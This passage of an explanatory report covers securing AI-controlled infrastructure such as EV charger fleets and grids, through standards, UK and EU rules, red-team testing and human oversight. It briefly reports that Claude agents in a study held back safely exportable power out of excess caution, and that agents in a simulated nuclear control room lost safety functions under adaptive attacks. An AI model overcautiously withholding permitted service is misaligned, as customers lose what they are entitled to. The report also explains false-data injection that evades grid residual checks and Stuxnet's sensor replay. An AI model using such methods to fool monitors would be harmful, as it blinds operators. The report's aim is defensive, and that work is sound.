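Keeping the old controller means paying for spare parts and maintenance on rarely used equipment, and staff have to practise using it. It will not help if it runs on the compromised server or if the AI system controls switching between the two.

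Attackers can also force a system into its fallback, often just by blocking its communications. The robotaxis that stopped in traffic and the fictional chargers that start when they lose contact both have this weakness. Designers should check what would happen if every device entered its fallback at once, at the worst hour of the year.

### Where the standards stand

IEC 62443 is the main series of international standards for industrial security. It calls for operators to divide a site into zones of equipment with similar security needs and to control the connections between zones, called conduits. Its four security levels range from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. An AI server and an automatic shutdown system belong in different zones.

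IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail. At level 2 of 4, for example, a shutdown that a plant seldom needs may fail at most once in 100 times. These figures describe faults, so a high grade does not show that a shutdown can resist an attacker. The standard does call for a security analysis where an attack is reasonably foreseeable. Its 2010 edition predates modern machine learning and gives no method for showing that a trained model is safe enough.

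ISO and IEC are trying to fill that gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers AI inside safety functions, AI used to design them, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow with requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the series also covers in general terms how security threats affect safety.

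ISO/IEC's volume of examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. CISA warns that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing. An operator that keeps AI out of the safety function doesn't have to wait for new standards. Its engineers can build the shutdown system under IEC 61508 and separate it from other systems under IEC 62443.

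### Spread out the chargers' starts

If each of the fictional company's chargers waits a random time of up to 10 minutes before starting, an attack on the whole fleet adds 240 MW a minute instead of 2,400 MW within seconds. With delays of up to 30 minutes, it adds 80 MW a minute.

The delay changes how fast demand rises but leaves the total at 2,400 MW, so the outcome depends on how much extra generation the grid operator can bring in meanwhile. The table compares random delays with dividing the chargers between two independent platforms of 1,200 MW each. It uses these assumptions:

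- About 1,600 MW of the grid's 1,800 MW reserve works, the same share as in Britain in 2019.
- Extra generation begins to arrive after two minutes, at 150 MW a minute.
- A sudden start also disconnects 350 MW of small generators, as happened in 2019, but a gradual one does not.

| What the intruder controls | Demand added | Largest gap with ample spare generation | Largest gap with only 500 MW spare |
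|---|---|---|---|
| All chargers, no delay | 2,400 MW at once | 2,750 MW | 2,750 MW |
| All chargers, up to 10 minutes | 240 MW a minute | 1,200 MW | 1,900 MW |
| All chargers, up to 30 minutes | 80 MW a minute | 160 MW | 1,900 MW |
| One of two platforms, no delay | 1,200 MW at once | 1,550 MW | 1,550 MW |
| One of two platforms, up to 10 minutes | 120 MW a minute | 240 MW | 700 MW |

With ample generation, either kind of delay keeps the gap within the 1,600 MW of working reserve. On an evening with only 500 MW to spare, which an attacker would choose, neither is enough. Using two platforms without a delay keeps the gap within the reserve on both evenings, but by only 50 MW. Using two platforms with a delay leaves a comfortable margin.

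A longer delay still helps on the bad evening because it gives people more time to respond. The gap passes 1,600 MW after about nine minutes with the shorter delay and about 26 minutes with the longer one. If the company cuts off its servers before then, chargers that are still counting down must also drop the orders they have accepted, or they would start anyway.

The company could also cap the fleet's total charging power at 1,500 MW. Each charger would accept only orders digitally signed by a small, separate computer, which would not sign orders that took the total above the cap. If every car needed 12 kWh a night, charging the whole fleet would take at least 3.2 hours instead of two. That is a modest delay for a limit that would hold even if an intruder controlled the AI and every other server.

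### What Britain's delay rule would catch

Britain already requires a random delay for private electric vehicle chargers. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait up to 10 minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate, and must be capable of waiting up to 30 minutes, as shown in the table. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) explains that the aim is to stop chargers from switching together after a power cut or in response to a signal such as a cheap tariff.

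The rule protects well against that sort of accident, but it might not stop an intruder who controlled the company's servers. The delay does not apply while a third party controls the charger to provide a service to the grid, since some of these services need an immediate response. It is unclear under the 2021 rules whether the charger company's orders count as such a service.

The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on the planned replacement rules, proposes that chargers skip the delay whenever they respond to a load controller, a company that adjusts customers' devices remotely. Orders from a hijacked platform would look like any other instruction from a load controller, so all 2,400 MW could start at once.

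An intruder might also be able to remove the delay where it does apply. The 2021 rules require the maximum delay to be remotely adjustable, and the UK government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* give load controllers the ability to adjust it. The government plans licence conditions to stop companies from using this ability in ways that endanger the grid, but these would not stop an intruder. A minimum that no remote command could change would be safer.

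Owners can also cancel the delay, for instance when they need the car soon. Some in the industry took this to mean that owners could switch it off permanently, and the UK government wants to limit the override to one charging session at a time.

Older equipment weakens the protection further. According to the UK government's *Regulations* guidance page, chargers sold before 30 June 2022 are exempt. If a quarter of the fictional fleet were that old and had no delay, an attack would add 600 MW at once from those chargers and 180 MW a minute from the rest.

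Applying the delay to every order that raises demand would close the largest gap, but the grid would lose services that absorb surplus power within seconds. Drivers charging overnight would notice little, but BEAMA, which represents British manufacturers of electrical equipment, wants delays only where there is a genuine risk of devices switching together. It fears wider use would undermine customers' comfort and confidence.

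A charger could instead measure the grid's frequency and stop by itself when the frequency fell too low. Each charger would need a slightly different threshold, so that they did not all stop together. This would let most fast services continue. The draft regulations include a similar safeguard, requiring an appliance to override any signal that would put people or property at risk. But a charger cannot detect that risk from its own order, which looks the same whether one charger receives it or 400,000 do.

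### When chargers lose contact or power

The 2021 rules require British chargers to be able to charge a car after losing their network connection, but do not specify how. A charger that starts immediately, as the fictional ones do, could therefore comply.

The UK government proposes that a device should keep doing what it was doing when it loses contact. Blocking the servers would then not cause any chargers to start. However, an intruder who ordered every charger to start and then cut the connection would leave them all running, and the company could not stop them. Orders that expire after, say, 15 minutes would prevent this, provided that each charger returns to its own stored schedule at a random time.

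After a power cut, a remotely controlled device would cancel its earlier schedule, wait for new instructions and spread out any demand that continues. Engineers could then reconnect a district more easily, unless the new instructions came from the same compromised platform. The government plans to publish these proposals as voluntary good practice first and make them law from 2029.

### What licensing adds

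From March 2028, companies that control household devices remotely in Britain will generally need a licence. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out a "load control check", which requires a licensed company to consider how its instructions could affect the grid and to look for irregularities in its data. Of the 25 organisations that responded on this point, 14 agreed with the draft condition and six disagreed, mostly because they found terms such as "adverse consequences" too broad.

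The department lets companies choose their own controls. If a company runs the check on the same servers as the AI, an intruder can skip it. The separate signing computer would also meet the requirement and be much harder to bypass.

Britain also plans stricter cyber duties for companies that control at least 300 MW, according to the UK government's *Large load controllers* policy paper. Both 1,200 MW platforms would far exceed that threshold, but nine platforms of about 267 MW each would fall below it. Dividing control further would therefore reduce the damage one breach could do, but every charger would be controlled by a company with lighter duties.

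### If the charger's own software is compromised

These delays, thresholds and signature checks are software inside the charger, so an attacker who replaces that software can remove them. The British rules require chargers to verify updates and to check at start-up that nobody has altered their software. According to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, a charger that detects an unauthorised change must notify its owner and may connect to the network only to send that notification.

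These checks would detect tampering with a charger or a forged update, but not an altered update that an attacker sent from the manufacturer's own systems with a valid signature. Such an update could make all the chargers start at the same preset time.

Only a safeguard outside the altered software can still limit the attack. A manufacturer could put the delay in a separate timer chip that updates cannot rewrite, but every charger would then need an extra part, and the manufacturer could not correct a mistake in the timer remotely.

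Using several manufacturers limits the damage without new hardware. If four manufacturers each supplied 100,000 of the chargers and shared no software, one altered update would start at most 600 MW of charging. But if both 1,200 MW platforms used chargers from the same manufacturer, one update could start all 2,400 MW, and dividing control between the platforms would not limit this attack. The authority record should therefore list how much power each manufacturer's updates can affect, as well as how much each platform controls.

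## Secure the model, its data and its suppliers, and test the result

Caps, delays and separate shutdowns limit the harm an attacker can do after breaking into an AI system. They do little to keep the attacker out, and they may have unnoticed flaws. An operator therefore also needs to protect the model, its data and its supply chain, and then have skilled people try to defeat all of these safeguards.

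### What each measure protects against

| Measure | Weakness it addresses | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of where training data came from | Poisoned training data | Readings that were already false when they arrived |
| Signed models and updates | Files altered on the way to the customer | Files altered before the provider signed them |
| Checks against physical laws | Readings that contradict each other | False readings that agree with each other |
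| Adversarial training | Small input changes that mislead the model | Kinds of attack missing from the training |
| Access control | Stolen passwords and excessive permissions | Misuse of permissions that someone needs for their job |
| List of software and model components | Known flaws in parts the operator didn't know it had | Flaws that nobody has discovered |
| Contract terms on remote access | A supplier's permanently open connection | An intruder who arrives during an approved session |

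A data provenance record lists the source and arrival date of each batch of training data, and every change made to it. The provider also stores a copy that nobody can overwrite. If investigators later find that an intruder had access from March to May, engineers can remove the data from those three months and retrain the model on the rest. Without the record, they would have to guess which data to trust.

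To sign a model, the provider uses a secret digital key to compute a code from the file. The customer's device can check the code but cannot produce one, so it will reject a file that anyone has changed since the signing. A signature does not show that the file was safe when it was signed, so the provider should keep the key on a separate machine and have two people approve each release. Devices should also reject older versions, since the signature on last year's flawed update is still valid.

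The fictional charger company could send each update to 4,000 chargers first and wait a week before sending it to the rest. Those 4,000 chargers draw at most 24 MW, so an update that malfunctioned immediately would do little harm. The trial would not catch an update written to malfunction on a preset date after that week.

Access control covers who may query the model as well as who may change it. An attacker without a copy of the model has to learn how it behaves by trying inputs, and a rate limit slows this down. Reducing the limit from one query a second to one a minute increases the time needed for 10,000 queries from less than three hours to almost a week. The AI system's own account also needs limited permissions, so that an intruder who takes it over cannot create accounts or change the alarm settings.

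With a component list (often called a software bill of materials), an operator can find out within minutes whether a newly announced flaw affects its equipment. It can also discover that two supposedly independent charging platforms use the same software library. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, requires manufacturers to draw up such a list, but only for the components they build in directly. It doesn't specifically require them to list training data or the older model they used to develop a new one, so an operator should ask for these in the contract.

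The contract should also require a supplier's remote connection to stay closed until the operator opens it for a named engineer and a specific job. It should require the supplier to report breaches of its own systems quickly and to impose the same terms on subcontractors. The operator also needs a switch on its own side to cut the connection, because a contract cannot stop an intruder.

### Checks against physical laws

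Grid companies check their readings by estimating the state of the whole grid and seeing how well the estimate explains each reading. In simplified form:

$$r=z-H\hat{x}$$

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x̂* is the estimated state and *H* describes how the grid's wiring turns a state into readings. The mismatch, *r*, is called the residual, and a large one sets off an alarm. An attacker who knows *H* can choose an error *c* and add *Hc* to the readings. The estimate then shifts by *c*, but the residual stays the same:

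$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}$$

This is the general form of the two false flow readings that cancelled each other out at the water main.

In work that Zografopoulos and colleagues review, a standard method for fooling image classifiers performed poorly against a model that detects false grid readings, because changes large enough to fool the model reliably also pushed the residual past the alarm threshold. A more sophisticated method got past both the model and the residual check, but the changes that hid the false readings best also tended to weaken their effect on the grid.

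Grid companies can make such calculations out of date by slightly changing the electrical properties of some lines at times an attacker cannot predict, an approach called moving target defence. False readings computed from the old *H* may then no longer cancel out. Companies can also combine the votes of several different detection models, because an input that evades one is often caught by another. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, combining the two methods takes fewer models and smaller changes to the lines.

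Changing the lines' settings makes the grid more expensive to run. It also won't stop an attacker who can read the new settings as soon as the company applies them, so the settings need as much protection as the readings.

### Adversarial training and its price

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answer for each altered input:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

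The inner part finds the small change *δ* that makes the error *L* as large as possible, which is the attacker's problem from earlier. The outer part adjusts the model's internal settings, *θ*, to make that worst error small on average.

The model usually becomes less accurate on normal data, because the most informative inputs may also be the easiest to exploit. Suppose a demand forecast combines two independent sources. One has a typical error of 10 MW, but an attacker could falsify its data in transit. The other is well protected but has a typical error of 30 MW.

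| Weight on the exposed source | Typical error without an attack | Shift if an attacker falsifies that source by 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (most accurate) | 9.5 MW | 90 MW |
| 50% | 15.8 MW | 50 MW |

Giving the sources equal weight cuts the attacker's influence by 44% but makes the everyday error two-thirds larger. This is worthwhile if the grid can easily absorb an extra 6 MW of error, but not if the attacker could falsify the source by twice as much. Adversarial training is therefore much more valuable when a range check limits how far the attacker can falsify the source.

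Elias and colleagues tried to improve robustness without disturbing what their model had already learned. They trained their outage detector on complete data, froze it, and trained a second network to correct it when an attacker blocks readings. The second network recovered most of the lost performance, even with up to 20% of the simulated grid's connection points blocked. Training it took 8 to 17 minutes on one graphics processor.

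However, each region of the grid needs its own second network, and that network's input must specify exactly which readings are missing. Elias and colleagues also trained and tested the second network on the same kind of attack, with the outage inside the blocked region. They left false readings and outages outside that region to later work.

Defences for language models also have drawbacks. The caution that kept Xia's Claude agents from making dangerous decisions also led them to hold back power that customers could safely have exported.

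A provider should report how the model performs both on normal data and under attack. It should also describe the attacker assumed in the second figure, because Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that adversarial training and similar fixed defences mainly protect against attacks their designers have already seen. Grids run continuously, so an intruder has plenty of time to study a model that never changes.

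### The provider's duties and the operator's

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks providers must guard against. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

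The operator's main cybersecurity duties come from the NIS2 Directive, which member states apply through national law. The directive covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and water. Article 21 requires them to manage risks through measures that include backups, access control, staff training and supply-chain security. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures.

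The fictional charger company probably has both sets of duties if its service is high-risk. It built the AI system and runs it under its own name, and NIS2 lists demand-response companies and charging-point operators in the electricity sector. A water company that buys a dosing model has only the operator's duties, unless it changes the model's purpose.

The two laws could leave some necessary work uncovered. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the cybersecurity rules in Article 15(5) do not mention organisational measures, whereas Article 21 of NIS2 does. Having two people approve each software release is one such measure. A provider could argue that Article 15 does not require it, even though without it, one stolen log-in might be enough to sign a malicious update. The AI Act's separate duty to run a quality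 management system may fill part of this gap.

Nolte and colleagues also find several of Article 15's terms unclear:

- An "appropriate" level of security has no figure attached to it.
- Performing "consistently" could mean never varying much or never falling below a minimum.
- The "lifecycle" might end when the provider stops supporting the system or when the last customer switches it off, which could be ten years later.
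- Every trained model makes some errors, so it is hard to say which of them count as "model flaws".

They also discuss assessing a system component by component. That suits a system assembled from several suppliers' parts, but components that work well alone can still fail when combined. For example, a forecasting model and a scheduling model might each pass their own tests, yet a small error in the forecast could cause a large error in the schedule. An assessor should test each component and then the complete system.

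The amended Article 25(4) in the European Union's July 2026 regulation requires a high-risk system's provider and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The duty does not apply to suppliers of free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

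Article 25(4) helps the provider more than the operator. It does not require the provider to accept limits on its remote access to a waterworks, so the operator has to negotiate those limits. The operator has a good reason to insist on them, because under NIS2 it remains responsible for the security of its supply chain.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act counts for Article 15

Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. In the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of those conditions, both the product and the manufacturer's processes must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements.

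On that summary alone, a provider could ignore attacks on the model. The essential requirements apply to digital products in general. They include access control, secure updates and the handling of known vulnerabilities, but do not specifically mention adversarial examples. A charger might meet all of them even though a slightly altered price forecast could cause its model to make errors.

A third condition in Article 12(1) should prevent this. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, its formal statement that a product meets the law, must show that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity Article 15 requires. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page supports this reading of the AI Act. According to the recital, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning.

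Article 42(3) is therefore better read as covering attacks on models only if the manufacturer has addressed them and the declaration shows this. A manufacturer can use one set of documents for both laws, but it still has to address poisoning and adversarial examples. Regulators should ask to see that work, since a recital is not binding and a manufacturer under pressure may prefer the simpler reading.

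The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness. If a charging model fails because a sensor breaks, the provider cannot rely on the Cyber Resilience Act to show that the model was robust enough. Article 12 also applies only from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, nine days after the high-risk duties for infrastructure begin.

Some AI systems cannot use the shortcut. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, and any remote processing by the manufacturer that a product needs to work. That includes a charger and its manufacturer's cloud service, but probably not a scheduling service that another company runs on its own servers. The scheduling service's provider would have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

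### The draft cybersecurity standard

Europe's standards bodies are trying to turn Article 15(5) into requirements that engineers can follow. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), deals with data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. For each, it covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, and to control their consequences. It also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on red-team testing, in which people play the attacker.

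The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. A provider could follow it closely and still leave a default password on the server, so the provider has to use other standards as well. An annex recommends organisational controls but does not require them, so much of the gap that Nolte and colleagues identified remains.

The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, if the provider justifies this in the technical documentation. Some flexibility makes sense, since a small controller may not have the computing power for several detection models. But an operator should read these justifications closely, because they show which techniques the provider did not use.

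The German standards body DIN (2026) lists 15 July 2026 as the end of the public consultation, and as far as public records show, the draft had not become a harmonised standard by early December. It may now move quickly, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that skips the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation are then left for the next version, so the first published standard may contain problems that reviewers have already reported.

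A published standard gains legal effect only when it is listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether each standard reflects the AI Act, then submits it for listing. Until it is listed, a provider can use the draft as a checklist, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

### Providers assess themselves

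Article 43(2) of the AI Act requires providers of infrastructure systems to assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before it goes into service. The July amendment kept this rule. It also added a list of the kinds of AI system for which a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out assessments, can seek designation. The list includes biometric systems but has no category for infrastructure.

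There are two main exceptions. If an infrastructure system also belongs to a product covered by Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure for that product, which may involve a notified body. The Cyber Resilience Act's own stricter procedures still apply to certain important and critical products, such as smart meter gateways.

Self-assessment has practical advantages. The provider knows the system best and can reassess it after every significant update without waiting for an inspector. Few outside assessors understand machine learning, industrial control and cybersecurity, and they would have to work from the same unfinished standards. Sharing the model and the plant's diagrams with another organisation also creates another place where an attacker could steal them.

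But the provider loses money if it finds a serious weakness shortly before a sale. It also chooses how much time and access its test team gets, so it can run a weak test and truthfully report that no attack succeeded. People who design a defence also tend to test it against the attacks they already had in mind.

For systems that could endanger many people, there is a stronger case for outside testing than for outside paperwork. Without waiting for the law to require it, an operator can make an attack test by an independent team a condition of purchase and ask for the full findings. Article 13 helps by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

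The Commission could also make outside assessment compulsory for infrastructure through a delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation. It would probably have to add infrastructure to the list of categories for notified bodies at the same time.

### Test in four stages

Attack tests should begin where mistakes are harmless and move gradually towards the real process.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
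|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data | The model and past readings | Inputs that cause large errors | The physical effect of those errors |
| Simulation | The model, connected to a simulated process | A series of bad decisions that build on each other | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Controllers, networks and safeguards, connected to a simulated process | Slow responses, weak log-ins and safeguards that don't work | Effects that appear only at full scale |
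| Supervised operation | The whole process, with limited authority for the AI | False alarms, forgotten connections and staff reactions | Attacks too dangerous to try on a live system |

The charger company could begin by feeding the model falsified prices from last winter and recording how the schedule changes. It would then connect the model to a simulation of 400,000 chargers and the grid. Next, it could put 50 real chargers from each manufacturer in a laboratory, run them from a copy of its servers and let the test team try to break in. Finally, it could give the AI control of 4,000 customers' chargers for one winter, with staff ready to switch them back to a fixed schedule.

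A simulation can miss a model's errors if its designers made the same assumptions as the model's designers. For example, Xia's safety check gave the wrong result because a record listed the wrong phase, and a simulation built from that record would not have shown the problem. Measuring a sample of the real equipment before the simulation begins is a cheap way to find such errors.

The amended Article 60 lets providers, alone or with an operator, test their Annex III systems in real-world conditions under a testing plan before the systems go on the market. Test attacks on a live process should be limited so that they do no harm even if every safeguard fails. If engineers make a significant change during a later stage of testing, they should repeat the earlier stages.

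### Use attackers who adapt

Replaying known attacks is a good way to check that an update hasn't broken an old defence, but it gives a poor estimate of how the system will do against a new attacker. In *NRT-Bench*, the simulated nuclear control room, AI agents lost safety functions far more often when the attacker generated new messages for each model than in replayed sessions. The two sets of trials also differed in other ways, so the new messages may not explain the whole difference.

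The test team should know how the defences work, because a determined attacker may find out. The team first attacks the system without the new defence, which shows whether its members are skilled enough to break anything. It then attacks the defended system and designs new attacks to get past whatever stopped it. After the engineers fix the weaknesses, the team starts again with a new time allowance.

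Each test report should describe the attacker's starting point, because a team with only the public app tests different things from a team with a supplier's log-in or one with full control of the AI servers. Tests that start with full control are the most important for safety, because they show whether the external limits work after every protection around the model has failed.

### What to measure and what counts as a pass

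The main result of a test should be the worst physical outcome the team caused, in units such as megawatts, milligrams per litre or minutes without water. Model accuracy can be misleading, as it was in Kortmann and Cramer's work on factories. An average across attacks is also misleading, because an attacker needs only one that works.

When people have to stop an attack, how quickly they detect it matters. Suppose the charger company relies on random delays of up to 30 minutes and has no cap on total power. On an evening with little spare generation, an attack exhausts the working reserve after about 26 minutes. If staff need 10 minutes to shut down the servers and cancel the orders, they have to notice the attack within about 16 minutes.

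Suppose staff notice 17 of 20 test attacks within 10 minutes, two after 40 minutes and one not at all. The company should fail the test because the other three attacks would have exhausted the reserve, even though a report could truthfully describe the typical detection time as under 10 minutes.

It could train staff to respond faster, but a cap would be more reliable. If a separate signing computer limits the fleet to 1,500 MW and the grid has 500 MW of spare generation, the largest gap is about 1,000 MW. The 1,600 MW of working reserve would cover that even if nobody noticed the attack.

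The company should write its pass criteria before the test, when nobody knows which result would be convenient. For the charger service, reasonable ones would be:

- A team with full control of the AI servers cannot push charging above 1,500 MW.
- A single manufacturer's update cannot start more charging than the reserve can cover.
- The defences don't leave more than an agreed share of cars uncharged on a normal morning.
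- The team has spent its full budget of time and can explain what stopped it.

The last criterion distinguishes a system that resisted the attack from one that passed because the test was poor. If the team failed because a laboratory server crashed, the result is not evidence that the defences work. A pass also applies only to the version tested and the access the team had, so the system needs another test when it gets a new model or supplier connection.

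### What 300 clean trials can prove

Random trials can put a limit on how often a system fails by accident. If it fails in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after 300 clean trials, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.01$$

If 300 trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, and 300 readings taken during one mild afternoon meet neither condition.

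Even for random inputs, a 1% failure rate may be too high. At that rate, someone who could make 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bigger problem is that attackers don't choose inputs at random. Suppose an attacker can make each of the next day's 24 hourly prices look slightly higher or lower. That gives 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. If only one of them makes a dangerous amount of charging happen at once, 300 random trials have about a 1 in 56,000 chance of including it.

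An attacker could change one price at a time and keep each change that raises the peak. If each price affects the peak separately, this search finds the dangerous pattern in about 24 steps. The system would have passed the random test but failed almost immediately against this simple search. Similarly, the learned grid controller that Tjhay and colleagues tested coped well with random faults but badly with a trained attacker.

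Counting attack teams instead of inputs gives a more honest result, though a discouraging one. If ten independent teams of similar skill all fail, the same formula gives:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.26$$

The next team of that kind could still have up to a 26% chance of success. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 teams, which no operator could afford. A foreign intelligence service might also be more skilled than any of them.

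Attack tests are therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at proving that none remain. To guard against the worst outcomes, an operator needs at least one safeguard simple enough to analyse completely. The charger company's signing computer is simple enough that engineers can prove it enforces the 1,500 MW cap for every possible order. They can then concentrate their testing on whether an intruder can change the cap or bypass the computer.

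## Prepare people to notice, take over, report and recover

A cap or a separate shutdown can contain an attack in its first minutes, but people have to find out what happened, decide when the AI system is fit to use again and inform a regulator. Sometimes they also have to notice the attack, which they are not especially good at. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 696 industrial security staff, in which human operators noticed 20% of the year's incidents and dedicated OT monitoring found 38%.

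### Why people fail to step in

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how one version of the Stuxnet software hid its effects on Iran's centrifuges by recording 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replaying them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build up. The recording went to both the control program and the operators' screens, so neither an attentive operator nor a software alarm had anything to react to. An AI system reading the same values would have been fooled too. More staff in the control room would not have helped, but a pressure gauge with its own wiring and display might have shown the pressure rising.

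Some attacks are also too fast for operators to stop. When all the fictional company's chargers start at once, the grid's frequency can fall in about three seconds to the level at which customers lose power. Process engineers commonly count on an operator's response to an alarm only if the operator has at least ten minutes to read it, check it and act. CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators know about them. People can still oversee such a system, but only beforehand, by approving the cap and the night's charging plan, or afterwards, by keeping the chargers off while engineers restore power.

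A person who has both time and accurate instruments may still follow bad advice. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this on students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right.

When the computer failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, the students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

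The participants were students in a laboratory, and the computer they used was far simpler than a modern AI system, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a trained grid operator would make the same mistake. The comparison is still worrying because both groups had everything they needed to answer correctly, yet the group with extra help did much worse when that help failed.

An attacker can exploit staff's trust in an AI system by leaving it accurate until the day of the attack. Improving the model may make the problem worse, because staff who see a bad recommendation once a year, rather than every week, probably won't stay in the habit of checking.

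### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

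Under Article 26, the operator must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the operator has reason to think normal use presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

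These duties fit accidents better than attacks. A provider could put the stop button on a screen that runs on the AI system's own server, where an intruder can disable it, and still claim to have provided one. The stronger reading is that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system if a foreseeable attack can prevent them from seeing what it is doing, especially since Article 15 requires the provider to protect the system against attacks. Neither article explicitly requires human oversight to keep working during such an attack, so the operator should include that requirement in the purchase contract.

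### Oversight that survives an attack

People can contradict a compromised AI system only if they have a reading the attacker does not control. For the charger company, this could come from the electricity networks' meters, shown on a display that does not run on the company's servers. If the chargers report 300 MW but the meters indicate 900 MW, staff can tell that something is wrong even if the AI system's screen shows no problem.

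As the flight simulation showed, people may not look at an independent instrument even when they have one. Software outside the AI's servers can continuously check the AI against the instrument. For slower decisions, an operator can write down an estimate from the instruments before seeing the AI's recommendation, at least for a sample of decisions each shift. This takes time, but it gives staff practice working without the AI.

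The person on duty needs the authority to switch the AI off at any hour without calling a manager. False alarms should not count against them, because staff who expect blame will wait until they are certain. The switch has to work without the AI's servers. At the charger company, the separate signing computer is a good place for the switch, because the chargers reject any start order that computer has not signed.

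Staff also need agreed triggers, because nobody argues well about thresholds during an emergency. The company might use these:

| Sign | What the person on duty does |
|---|---|
| The networks' meters and the chargers' reports differ by more than 100 MW for five minutes | Stops signing new start orders |
| A supplier's remote session has no matching work order | Closes the connection |
| A charger's log contains an order that is missing from the AI service's log | Disconnects the AI servers |
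| Any two of these within an hour | Disconnects the servers and all suppliers, and calls the incident team |

CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often the real event happens, and the result is sobering. Suppose an hourly check gives a false alarm in 0.1% of hours, which is about nine a year. If a real attack comes once in 100 years and the check catches 95% of attacks, the chance that any particular alarm is real is:

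$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+8{,}760\times0.001}\approx0.001$$

Roughly one alarm in 900 would be genuine, so staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If a second, independent check raises a false alarm in 1% of hours, both checks would raise one in the same hour only about once in 11 years. If the second check also has a 95% detection rate, about one in 11 alarms raised by both checks would be genuine.

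More disruptive responses should therefore require stronger evidence. Refusing new start orders for an hour delays some charging and does little other harm, so one sign is enough. Disconnecting every supplier is more disruptive and can usually wait for two signs or one very clear one. But staff should not dismiss the first alarm just because the second check shows no problem, since the attacker may have falsified it.

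Drills show whether these preparations work. In one useful drill, the trainer falsifies the AI system's screen but leaves the independent display correct, without telling staff which is which. In another, staff work a whole shift without the AI. Both drills require the people who run the process to attend, but many exercises leave them out. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that security leaders told SANS, a company that trains security staff, that enterprise IT security staff must attend 83% of their OT exercises, while plant managers and frontline engineers and operators must attend only 58%.

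Small utilities will find such advice hard to follow. The IT Nerd (2026) quotes a related complaint from John Strand, who owns a security company, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. He thinks most recommendations for OT are good but ignore what it takes to change equipment that has run for decades and cannot be switched off without disrupting service. A waterworks with three employees could at least practise one thing each quarter, starting with dosing chemicals by hand for a day.

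### Running by hand

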